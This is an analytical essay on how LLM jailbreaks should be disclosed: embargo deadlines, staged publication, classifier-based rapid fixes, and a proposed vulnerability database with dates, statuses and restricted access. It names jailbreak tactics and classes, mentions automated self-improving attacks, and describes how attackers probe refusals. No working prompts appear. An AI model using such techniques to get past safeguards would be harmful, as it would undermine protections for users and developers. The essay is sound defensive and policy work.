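Several groups have proposed ways to speed up the disclosure of jailbreaks or AI flaws, but hardly any set a deadline in days. The most specific deadlines are in the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft about security incidents involving AI agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft on 4 August as a request for comments, with contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive report the draft's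 time limits.

| Proposal | Who hears before the public | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Barton-Cooper and Gleave** | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time | A "limited embargo" with reasonable time to fix; no number |
| **Longpre and Appel** | Developers, model hubs, hosting services, app makers and government agencies | A coordination centre sets the period and considers extensions; no number |
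| **Anthropic** | Government counterparts, for significant jailbreaks | Mitigation begins "immediately" for the most severe class; no number for notice or publication |
| **CNAS** | US agencies, which would also authorise publication | A swifter response to higher risks; no number |
| **SAFE draft** | Affected organisations and customers | Affected parties as soon as possible, customers within 72 hours; a confidential report in four business days, a factual report in 30 days and an update on repairs in 90 |

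SAFE's deadlines apply to organisations that have had an incident, so they would not bind someone who finds a jailbreak. But the draft usefully separates the first warning, which takes hours or days, from the full account, which takes weeks.

Same-day notice to every developer increases the risk of a leak. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that when a flaw transfers between systems, reporting it before a fix exists can be riskier. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, because wider sharing under embargo has increased the risk of leaks, slowed the release of patches and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. This objection is strongest for organisations that only use the affected product and have to wait for someone else's fix. Developers vulnerable to the same jailbreak each have to make their own fix, so telling one of them later delays its work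 on a fix. FLARE-AI could make same-day notice easier once Zhu and colleagues have its routing fully working.

Anthropic's promise of immediate action covers very few cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. The promise also takes effect only after Anthropic has confirmed the severity. Anthropic sets no deadline for doing so, though it is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

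If higher severity ratings meant shorter embargoes, the jailbreaks that take longest to fix could become public first, because graders using Anthropic's draft rating scale may raise a jailbreak's rating if no fix is likely soon. CERT/CC's policy has the same conflict, since a serious threat shortens its schedule and a difficult repair lengthens it. One solution is to let severity determine how quickly developers hear of a jailbreak and start blocking it, and let the difficulty of the fix determine how long the details stay private.

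Early notice to governments is also mostly voluntary. Anthropic has promised to notify officials "quickly" and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes such briefings as voluntary and often informal, and says the developer and the agency agree on what is useful to share.

### How quickly developers can block a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that jailbreaks take a long time to fix. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They tried six published strategies on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mistral. A classifier checked each prompt before it reached the model.

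The defenders saw only a few successful examples of each strategy. A language model then generated 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues used the imitations and harmless questions to build five kinds of defence. They tested the defences on new prompts that used the same strategies and on altered versions meant to represent attackers adapting to the defence.

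The best defence, retraining the input classifier, cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the original strategies and more than 15 on the altered ones after seeing one example of each strategy. A 60% success rate, for example, would fall to under 0.25% on the originals and under 4% on the altered versions. Filters that searched the text for patterns also worked well on the originals, but much less well on the altered versions.

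After retraining, the classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions. This result may be too favourable, because the harmless questions in training and testing came from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier probably adapted to it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise jailbreaks after they succeeded. Above all, the study measured how many examples a defence needs, not how many days a company takes to build, test and release it. The models are now old, and a real attacker could keep adapting instead of trying one prepared variation.

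More recently, Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5's classifier to block the Amazon researchers' technique within the 18 days that the export controls lasted in June 2026. Anthropic also spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with officials and Amazon, so the training may have been much faster. But the company was under unusual pressure because its newest model was offline, and it had to block only one known technique.

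The new classifier in Anthropic's quick fix also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted a similar trade-off in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic. It released Fable 5 knowing that its biology classifiers would wrongly block many legitimate questions and pass them to a less capable model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might also see more false positives from a third set of safeguards, on AI development, as the company refined them against new threats. A developer can therefore often block a jailbreak quickly if it blocks some harmless requests too, then spend weeks reducing the false positives.

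Google and its critics are probably each right, but about different tasks. Retraining a model to remove the underlying weakness may take a long time and may never fully succeed, while blocking a known technique with a classifier appears to take days or weeks. A deadline for blocking the technique is reasonable. If finders had to wait for retraining, they might never be able to publish.

### Four levels of publication

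Finders can publish some of the information about a jailbreak and withhold the rest. The table divides this information into four levels. The suggested timings are based on the evidence on fixes and are not an agreed standard.

| What the finder reveals | Example | Who benefits | When to reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **That a jailbreak exists** | "A universal jailbreak for hacking requests affects models A and B. We reported it on 2 March." | Customers and officials, who can ask what the developer is doing | To the public within days |
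| **Its general class** | "It disguises a request as a different kind of task." | Developers the finder has not reached, and testers | To the public once the affected hosted models block it |
| **The method** | An explanation from which a specialist could rebuild the attack | Affected developers first, then researchers working on defences | To developers at once; to the public only after variants fail too |
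| **The working prompt with outputs** | The full text and the model's answers | Affected developers and trusted testers, who need to reproduce the attack | To them at once; dangerous answers never to the public |

Project Zero already publishes the first level for software. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the supplier and product, the report date and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The team does not think this helps attackers much, since all complex software has flaws. Publishing the same details about a jailbreak would not help them much either, because they already assume that models have jailbreaks. The main risk is that a public notice could direct attackers to the models with the weakest safeguards, especially if it says that the jailbreak works on many subjects.

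A description of the general class gives attackers a place to start, so it should usually wait for a fix.

Researchers have good reason to publish methods eventually. Peng and colleagues could test their defences only because other researchers had described the six strategies, and FAR.AI built its attacks mostly from public techniques. If every method stayed secret, independent researchers would have much less to test defences against.

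The policies of CERT/CC and Project Zero both favour withholding a working jailbreak prompt, even when other details are published. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC continued to withhold exploits when it introduced its 45-day rule in October 2000. Project Zero does publish demonstration code, because attackers can almost never use it without much more work, but they can use a complete jailbreak prompt as it is. Harmful outputs, such as instructions for a weapon, also remain dangerous after the model is fixed.

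*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, shows how researchers can separate these levels. Its public material includes cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results. Only affected providers and peer reviewers can get the full transcripts and learn which provider made which model. The researchers can also give these recipients a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files. If someone later questions the evidence, anyone with the files can recompute the code to check that they are unchanged. A finder could publish such a code on the day of the report to prove later that they had the jailbreak first, so those who want credit would have one less reason to post the prompt on social media.

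### A disclosure with dates

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a recent disclosure to several organisations of flaws in systems that AI agents use for commerce. These flaws were not jailbreaks, but the finders faced the same decisions about timing.

- **6 July 2026:** The researchers notified CORALOS, Fetch.ai and the team behind Google's AP2 at the same time and began a 90-day embargo.
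- **Later in July:** They released a preprint about the attacks, without the exact code locations or working exploits. Google's reward programme for open-source software had declined the AP2 reports, and the other two organisations had not yet given their responses.
- **4 October 2026:** The embargo was due to end, and the researchers planned to release the full technical details and exploit code.

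All three had the same time to respond, unlike the vendors in CERT/CC's VU#667211. The preprint also warned the public about the kind of attack long before the details were due to be published.

Developers of hosted models would probably need less than 90 days to block a reported jailbreak technique. The planned release on day 90 would be harder to defend, because publishing a complete prompt could expose users of any model whose developer had not replied.

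### Open-weight models

People who set disclosure deadlines for software assume that a fix will eventually exist and that users can install it. Neither is certain for an open-weight model. The developer can release a safer version, but some people will keep using the old one, and attackers have a strong reason to do so.

Companies that offer the model to the public can still protect their own services. The most effective defence Peng and colleagues tested filtered prompts before they reached the model, and two of their three test models were open-weight. A hosting company could add such a filter without changing the weights. Longpre and Appel propose sending reports to model hubs and hosting services before the public sees them, which would give these companies time to add a filter. A ready-made classifier, or examples to train one, would help them more than a warning alone.

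No embargo is long enough to get private copies of an open-weight model fixed. But a skilled attacker who has the weights can often remove the model's refusals in other ways, so a published jailbreak is of little use to them. It is more useful to someone who can run the model but can't modify it. The greater danger is usually that the same method works on more capable hosted models. The finder should therefore base the publication date mainly on when those models block the method, and warn known hosts of the open-weight model well before then.

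### A developer that does not answer

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes two options for a finder whose supplier has stopped responding: warning the supplier and then publishing an advisory, or asking CERT/CC to help make contact. Deadlines work for software flaws because the supplier knows that the details will come out. Publishing the details of a jailbreak to enforce a deadline could harm people who have nothing to do with the dispute.

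When a supplier says it will not fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the technical details immediately, because the supplier has in effect declared that the flaw is not a security problem. This reasoning fails for jailbreaks, because a developer's view that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability does nothing to protect the victims of malware written with it. Applying the rule to jailbreaks would let finders publish attacks on every developer that excludes them from its vulnerability programme.

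If a developer does not reply, it is safer for the finder to publish only the jailbreak's existence, the date of the report and the lack of a reply. The finder could have done this after SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to the October 2025 report. This puts less pressure on a developer than the threat of full publication, and a developer that cares little about its reputation might ignore it. A government agency that already had the details could apply more pressure without releasing them.

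### A method that is already public

If someone has already posted a working jailbreak, an embargo no longer protects anyone from that text. The finder should tell every developer at once, and a coordinator can warn the public immediately. The closest software precedent is Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, although a hosted model may take less time to fix.

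Even if a version of the technique is already public, the finder should not publish everything. The public version may be vague or work only occasionally, in which case publishing the finder's reliable prompt would make the problem worse. But public examples help defenders too, because any developer can use them to train a classifier without waiting for a report.

### One developer fixes early

Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as disclosure, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. Attackers probably did something similar with the Log4j release candidate. A software supplier that patches a shared flaw early can therefore endanger other suppliers' customers.

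An early fix to a hosted model reveals less than an early software patch. Outsiders can't read the new classifier, and only people who already have the jailbreak are likely to notice that it has stopped working. The developer can therefore block the jailbreak at once, without waiting for its competitors, as long as it doesn't announce how the jailbreak worked. This is an advantage over software, where suppliers often have to release patches together.

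The secrecy isn't perfect, because Anthropic tells Fable 5 users when it has blocked a request, and attackers can learn from repeated refusals. CNAS describes an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute that improves itself using only a model's responses. Limits on repeated attempts would slow this kind of probing.

An open-weight developer reveals much more when it releases a fix, because anyone can run the old and new versions side by side and look for requests that only the old one answers. That comparison could point attackers towards the same weakness in other companies' models, so this developer has the strongest reason to agree on a release date with those companies.

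## What an AI vulnerability database should record

A company that reads a public warning about a jailbreak will want to know whether the models it uses are still vulnerable. Administrators could look up Log4Shell under a single CVE number, but nobody keeps an equivalent record for jailbreaks. A new database could borrow much of its design from existing collections of AI flaws and incidents.

### What the existing collections count as an entry

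The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a US non-profit called the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is closest to CVE in name. It started with 13 "vulnerabilities", which were general types of failure modelled on CVEs, and 5 "reports", which were single examples of a failure. It relaunched in 2026 with 277 new reports but no new vulnerabilities. *What's New in AVID* (Majumdar) explains that none were added because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) also calls for clear standards for classifying weaknesses specific to AI.

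AVID's *Database* sorts reports by the strength of their evidence. An "issue" is based on one sample or a handful, and an "advisory" is based on several incidents. A "measurement" has data and a metric, and a "detection" is a measurement that passes a critical threshold or a statistical test. Within these types, entries vary a lot in how much they cover. The first 58 reports of 2026 copy CVEs for AI software. The next 66 describe jailbreaks and prompt injections, mostly one technique tried on many models. At least the next 50 are about a single model, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, because AVID gives each test in an automated scan its own number.

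AVID (2026) lists a jailbreak, AVID-2026-R0067, with scores for 19 models, all on a request about an illegal drug. The scores run from 50 to 95, and a high score means that the jailbreak worked well. In R0281, a scan of a Mistral model, AVID uses "score" for the share of tests the model passed, so a high score means the model did well. The scan entry is otherwise more informative. It names Mistral as the developer and Together AI as the company running the model, and it reports that one automated checker passed all 256 of the model's answers while another passed only 164. Neither entry has a field for whether anyone told the developer or whether the attack still works.

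Each entry at 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, describes a flaw that researchers submitted. The public page gives a summary, severity ratings, the affected models, some scores, the finders' names and two dates. Paying customers also get the full prompts, variants and signatures for detecting the attack. 0DIN has counted as many as 796 withheld reports alongside its 92 public ones. The entry *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hex Recipe Book" Tactic* lists 11 affected models but gives scores for only 7 and no test dates. 0DIN dates the disclosure to July 2025, yet the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Someone must have added results later, but readers can't tell when.

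The LVE (language model vulnerabilities and exposures) Project has the best structure for retesting. Each entry covers one flaw and has a folder for every affected model. The folder holds the prompt, the settings and a checker, a small program that decides whether an answer passes, so anyone can rerun the test. Every recorded attempt has a time and a result. However, the project's code last changed on 12 March 2024, according to Good First Issue's *lve-org/lve*. LVE also publishes its exact prompts, which would be dangerous for a serious jailbreak.

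MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database (AIID) mainly record events. ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and MITRE, which runs it, also collects incident reports. Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE shares these reports with other organisations but offers no way to make them public. AIID gathers incidents covered in the news, so it would normally miss a jailbreak that a researcher reported privately.

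| Collection | One entry is | Upkeep | Does it show whether a flaw still works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AVID** | One occurrence of a failure, from a CVE to a single automated test | Active in 2026, with new releases planned every one to two weeks | No |
| **LVE** | One flaw, with a test for each model | No code changes since March 2024 | It has dated results, but they are old |
| **0DIN** | One submitted flaw, often tested on several models | Active in 2026 | Not on its public pages |
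| **MITRE ATLAS** | One attack or incident | Open to reports in 2025 | Its form is for reporting events, not retests |
| **AIID** | One incident from the news | Open to reports in 2025 | No; it records past events |

AVID's numbering had reached at least 681 by 17 March 2026, the date on the scan listed under that number. The project is clearly active, but readers can't tell from new entries whether the old ones are still accurate.

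### From a report to a record

Two proposed report formats supply most of the fields a database needs at the start. Longpre and Appel want each AI Flaw Report to identify the system, give timestamps, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and include tags that help recipients set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend statistics on how often the bad output appears.

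FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that grew out of that proposal, produces two versions of each report file. One holds the reporter's answers in JSON, a common format. The other, in JSON-LD, adds links between the answers so that a program can connect a model to its developer or to other reports about it.

| Part of a FLARE-AI report | Fields |
|---|---|
| **Core** | Reporter, system, type of flaw, description, kinds of impact, time |
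| **For reproducing the flaw** | Session identifiers that let the developer find its logs, steps to reproduce, statistics, evidence files |
| **For deciding what to do** | People affected, location, policies violated, whether the flaw is public |

A sample report published by Longpre and colleagues shows how easily such reports can become imprecise. It covers researchers who worked out part of a model's weights through its API. The report lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines three ways of reaching the model, and gives the version as GPT-3.5-Turbo. But according to the description, the researchers extracted the weights of two other models, ada and babbage. The report also describes the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon" instead of giving a count.

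A more basic gap is that a report describes one moment. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems on nearly 30 kinds of information, including mitigations and plans to publish, but not the results of later retests. That omission is reasonable for a form that someone fills in once, but a database entry has to keep changing after the finder is no longer involved, so it needs rules for who may add what.

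### One entry per technique

Under CVE's counting rules, a jailbreak that works on three companies' models would probably get three entries. A database meant to reveal shared weaknesses should give each technique one entry, with a row for each affected system. LVE already does something similar with its folders.

It is harder to decide where one technique ends and another begins. 0DIN tags its "Hex Recipe Book" jailbreak with five technique labels. A separate entry for each label would scatter one jailbreak across five pages, but an entry for every combination of components would have produced 1,500 entries from FAR.AI's leaderboard test alone. A better unit is the complete method that obtains the forbidden answer, with its components as tags. Curators could then apply these rules:

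- A rewording, a translation or a new forbidden subject is a variant. It goes under the existing entry with its own test results.
- A variant becomes a separate entry if it still works on a model whose safeguards block the original and fresh rewordings of it. Blocking one exact text proves nothing about where the technique ends.
- If two people report the same technique, they share an entry, and each gets credit with a date.
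- If curators find that two entries cover the same technique, they keep the older number and redirect the newer one to it. They never delete or reuse a number.
- Every entry lists the names and numbers that other collections use.

The last rule is already needed. The "Hex Recipe Book" jailbreak has both a case number at 0DIN and the identifier AVID-2026-R0060. Promptfoo, a company that keeps a database of flaws drawn from research papers, stores its own identifiers in a field called "cveId", though they are not CVE identifiers. One of them is for models refusing harmless requests.

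Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI suggested using software that compares the meaning of reports to find duplicates. This should catch most rewordings, but two very different texts can exploit the same weakness. Testing whether one safeguard stops both texts gives better evidence of a shared weakness, but a developer has to build that safeguard first. Until then, curators would have to mark some groupings as provisional.

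### Which system, and how it was tested

Each row should describe a test that someone else could repeat. It should list the model and version, the access route, the company running the model, the safeguards in place, the test date, and the number of attempts and successes. It should also name the grading method, since two checkers gave such different results for the same Mistral model.

Outsiders often can't see which safeguards are active, so they can write "as offered to the public on 28 February", and the developer can later add its classifier's version in a restricted field. Session identifiers also belong in a restricted field because, while they let a developer find the exact conversation in its logs, they would also let other people with access to those logs find the jailbreak.

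The database should also record tests in which no attempt succeeded. Otherwise, a reader can't distinguish a model that resisted 300 attempts from one that nobody tested. 0DIN's list of "affected" models has the opposite problem, since it includes four models with no score.

### Six dates

AVID gives only one date for the "Hex Recipe Book" jailbreak, 19 February 2026. It gives the same date to 60 of the 66 consecutive jailbreak and prompt-injection entries around it, so this is probably the day AVID imported them. 0DIN's page for the jailbreak gives a disclosure date of 3 July 2025 and a publication date of 13 February 2026. Anyone using AVID's date to measure how long developers had known about the jailbreak would underestimate it by more than seven months.

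0DIN's dates are also hard to interpret because the label "Disclosed On" doesn't specify who received the disclosure. 0DIN published the "Hex Recipe Book" entry 225 days after disclosure, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Educational Research Document" Tactic* after 377 days, and *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Analytical Log Forensics" Tactic* after only 3 days. That last jailbreak affected eight models, and 0DIN rated its social impact "Level 4: High Risk" but its severity "Low". If the developers had only three days' warning, 0DIN published very quickly, but the short gap may mean little if they had known for longer.

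A database should therefore store six dates separately:

| Date | Applies to | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Discovered** | The technique | How long the finder kept it private |
| **Reported** | The technique | How long the database or coordinator took to act |
| **Notified** | Each developer | Whether every developer had the same time to respond |
| **Mitigated** | Each system | How long the fix took to reach that access route |
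| **Last retested** | Each system | How far a reader can rely on the status |
| **Published** | Each level of detail | Whether the public learned of the method before a fix |

Developers will know best when a weakness was mitigated, but they may prefer to report an early date. The entry should show the developer's date and the date of the first outside retest that supports it.

### Status when the developer installs the fix

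Software suppliers can already use the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format to tell customers whether a known flaw affects a product and how far the response has got. It has four statuses: "under investigation", "affected", "fixed" and "not affected". A supplier that chooses "not affected" has to explain why, for example because its product never runs the faulty code. FLARE-AI supports VEX, but Longpre and colleagues list its status indicators as "exploited", "investigating" and "remediated", which don't match the four. "Exploited" differs most, because it describes what attackers have done rather than the state of a product.

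Vultron, the protocol for disclosures that involve many suppliers, tracks six yes-or-no facts about a case:

1. The supplier knows about the flaw.
2. A fix is ready.
3. Users have the fix.
4. The public knows about the flaw.
5. A working exploit is public.
6. Someone has seen attacks.

The first three facts can only occur in that order, so they allow four combinations. The last three can occur in any combination, which gives eight, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 possible states. Each supplier has its own version of the first three facts, while all suppliers share the last three. This suits a jailbreak database because the shared facts can go at the top of an entry and the others in each system's row.

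The two systems need some changes for hosted models. Vultron records separately whether a fix is ready and whether it has been deployed. For ordinary software, weeks may pass between the two, but the developer of a hosted model may prepare and deploy a fix within an hour. Partners' products can get the fix later, so each access route needs its own deployment date. For an open-weight model, the fix may never reach every copy.

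Vultron also assumes that a case doesn't return to an earlier state, which is normally true once customers have installed a software fix. But a hosted model can become vulnerable again overnight if the developer loosens a classifier that blocked too many harmless requests, or replaces the model while keeping its name. A database therefore needs a "regressed" status.

The following statuses adapt VEX for jailbreaks.

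| Status | Meaning for a jailbreak | Change from VEX |
|---|---|---|
| **Under investigation** | Somebody is testing the system | None |
| **Affected** | The jailbreak worked in a dated test | Customers may have nothing to install |
| **Mitigated** | The developer made a change, and a retest found no success | Replaces "fixed", which sounds permanent |
| **No success found** | The system resisted a stated number of attempts without any known change | Replaces "not affected", which nobody can usually prove |
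| **Regressed** | The jailbreak works again after a mitigation | New |
| **Disputed** | The developer disagrees with the result or its importance | New; appears beside another status |

"Disputed" has to be added to another status because it describes a disagreement between people. CERT/CC's 2025 note would have been clearer if it had listed DeepSeek as "affected, disputed" instead of "not affected", and linked to the company's statement.

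Curators also need a rule for "regressed". Suppose a jailbreak's true success rate stays at 0.5%. A retest of 300 attempts would miss it about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰), and a single success in the next 300 attempts would not show that anything had changed. Curators should use "regressed" only when the new success rate is clearly higher than any rate consistent with the earlier retest.

### An illustrative entry

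The entry below is an invented example. Its fields combine those of AVID, LVE, 0DIN and FLARE-AI with the statuses above. It describes the jailbreak from earlier examples, which gets models A, B and C to answer questions about hacking.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| **Identifier** | EXAMPLE-1; no other known names |
| **Kind** | Jailbreak; many hacking requests, single exchanges only |
| **Severity** | CJS-3 (high) on all three models, rated 9 March |
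| **Discovered and reported** | 27 February; 2 March |
| **Published** | Existence on 6 March; general class and method withheld |
| **Known attacks** | None reported by the developers |
| **Restricted file** | Prompt, variants, model answers, session identifiers |

The developers of all three models received notice on 2 March.

| System | First test, 28 February | Mitigated | Latest retest | Status |
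|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, on the developer's website** | 7 of 10 | 14 March | 0 of 300 on 1 September | Mitigated |
| **A, in a partner's coding tool** | 8 of 10 | 9 April | 0 of 300 on 10 April; 36 of 300 on 1 September | Regressed |
| **B, through the developer's interface** | 4 of 10 | No | 118 of 300 on 1 September | Affected, disputed |
| **C, version 1, downloaded with no filter** | 9 of 10 | Not possible for existing copies | 264 of 300 on 3 March | Affected |
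| **C, version 2, downloaded with no filter** | Not yet released | 5 May | 0 of 300 on 6 May | Mitigated |

A company that uses model A through the coding tool can see that a general announcement from Developer A would have misled it, because the jailbreak had stopped working in April but now succeeds 12% of the time. The company can ask the partner what changed and limit the tool's access to sensitive systems until the partner answers.

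Developer B's customers can read B's objection next to the test results. If B argues that the model's answers contain nothing useful, a customer may agree, but can still see that the model didn't refuse. The dispute also affects everyone else, because the database shouldn't publish the general class of the jailbreak while a hosted model is still vulnerable to it.

A company running version 1 of model C should move to version 2 or add a filter. It doesn't need to wait for a September retest, because the file hasn't changed. Developer D, whose model refused ten times in the earlier example, could ask for the restricted file and run a longer test.

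Software should be able to read every one of these statuses, including the uncertain ones that CERT/CC's machine-readable note left out.

### What attackers could learn

Like the proposed clearinghouse, a database that stored working jailbreaks would be a target for theft. The safest public entry leaves out the method, the prompt and any harmful answer, and its title doesn't name the trick. Existing collections are more open. AVID's entry R0067, for example, describes how a jailbreak works and shows which of 19 models were most vulnerable to it.

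Someone has to keep the prompt so that it can be retested. The database could hold only the public entry and a cryptographic commitment to the restricted file, while two or three independent testing groups hold encrypted copies of the file. Anyone who broke into the database would then get no attacks. The testing groups would still be targets, and a small group could lose its copy or close down.

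Status changes can help attackers too. If a jailbreak's text is already circulating, anyone who has it can see from a "regressed" status that it is worth trying again. The database's operators should warn the developer and the companies using the model at once, but wait a few days before publishing the change. The delay should have a fixed limit, or a developer could hide a regression by never responding.

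Some companies that use a model need protection before the public learns about a flaw. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives software suppliers 120 days to fix a flaw or publish an advisory, and lets VulnCheck share details with its own customers in the meantime. Under Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, customers may get protective filters when the supplier gets the report. For jailbreaks, filters are better than sharing details because a customer can block an attack without reading it. A skilled customer might still work out part of the method by testing what the filter blocks.

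### Stale entries and the cost of retesting

A stale entry may keep a customer away from a model that is now safe, or reassure a customer whose model has become vulnerable again. LVE's documentation uses a test from October 2023 as an example. Readers can at least tell from the date that they shouldn't apply the result to current models, which they can't tell from AVID's import dates.

The database can limit this problem by making statuses expire. For instance, if nobody has retested a hosted system for 90 days, its status could change to "mitigated, unverified since 1 June". The status of an open-weight model doesn't need to expire because the weights stay the same, though testers may still discover better variants of the attack.

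Frequent retesting would be expensive. Testing each of 0DIN's 888 public and withheld reports 300 times on each of 20 models would take about 5.3 million attempts. Testing each report ten times per model would take about 178,000. For comparison, FAR.AI's test of four models used several hundred thousand prompts, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Ten attempts are enough for a first check, because they have at least a 95% chance of catching a returning jailbreak that succeeds at least 26% of the time. Testers could save the longer runs for severe jailbreaks, new model versions and changes to safeguards. The first check might miss a jailbreak that returned with a lower success rate, and a patient attacker could still use it.

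Much of the software already exists. 0DIN has released some of its tests through Garak and PyRIT, two tools that scan models for weaknesses, and sells a scanner that can repeat tests on a schedule and chart success rates over 90 days. But testers also need new variants that developers haven't trained their classifiers on, and writing those requires people who know how jailbreaks work. Developers could pay a fixed annual fee for this work and give testers accounts that their monitors won't suspend, as long as the safeguards on those accounts work exactly as they do for the public.

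### Unfair comparisons between developers

The number of entries for a company depends partly on how much its models have been tested, so it is a poor measure of safety, though journalists and customers will be tempted to use it as one. On AVID, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 would look extremely unsafe by this count, mainly because someone ran a full scan of it. Even a test that a model passes can add to the total. A developer that invited outside testing would therefore look worse than one that blocked it.

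The public pages should not show totals for each developer, and they should show untested systems as prominently as vulnerable ones. Fair comparisons need the same attacks, number of attempts, grading method and test period for every model. FAR.AI built its leaderboard to make such comparisons, arguing that developers had previously described their safeguards in their own terms. The database could link to such tests and keep them separate from its ordinary entries.

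Even a shared test can't make comparisons between models completely fair. Researchers develop more attacks against popular models, so a random sample of known jailbreaks may work best against those models. A developer can also train a model against a fixed set of attacks, which can raise its score without making it much safer. Readers could still download the entries and make a misleading ranking, though the number of attempts in every row would make the mistake easier to expose.

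### Who decides on access

0DIN's sales of early access can support rewards for finders, but they also give it a reason to keep reports private. A shared database should base access on what people need to do:

| Group | What it can see |
|---|---|
| **The public** | The entry without the method, plus any details that have become safe to publish |
| **Companies using or hosting an affected model** | Early warnings, filters and the status of their own access route |
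| **Developers** | The full attack, if it works on their model or they have a good reason to test it |
| **Approved testers** | The files they need for a particular retest |

The third row raises a problem that is less common in software vulnerability databases. When a jailbreak works on several models, the text Developer A needs to protect its own model is also a working attack on B's and C's. The database's operator can record every download, give recipients slightly different copies to help trace leaks, and let some developers test through a supervised system that never shows them the text. These safeguards would slow access for developers with a legitimate need, and supervision would not stop someone from working out the method.

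An independent non-profit or an existing coordinator such as CERT/CC could maintain the public entries, and a panel could decide on restricted access. The panel should include developers, companies that host models, and outside researchers, and it should publish its criteria and the number of requests it refuses. Developers could correct facts and add statements about results for their own models, but they should not be able to remove those results or vote on access to them. If curators don't settle a dispute by a set deadline, the entry should show both positions.

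These rules may be unfair to small developers and foreign companies. Longpre and colleagues warn that large organisations may benefit most from machine-readable reports, because they have the staff to connect their systems. A simple web page and email alerts would reduce that advantage. It is harder to decide what to do about a developer whose government might demand a copy of every restricted file. If the panel excludes that developer, its customers stay exposed, but admitting it means every other company must accept the risk of a leak. Supervised testing is probably the best compromise, but the developer would have to trust the supervisor.
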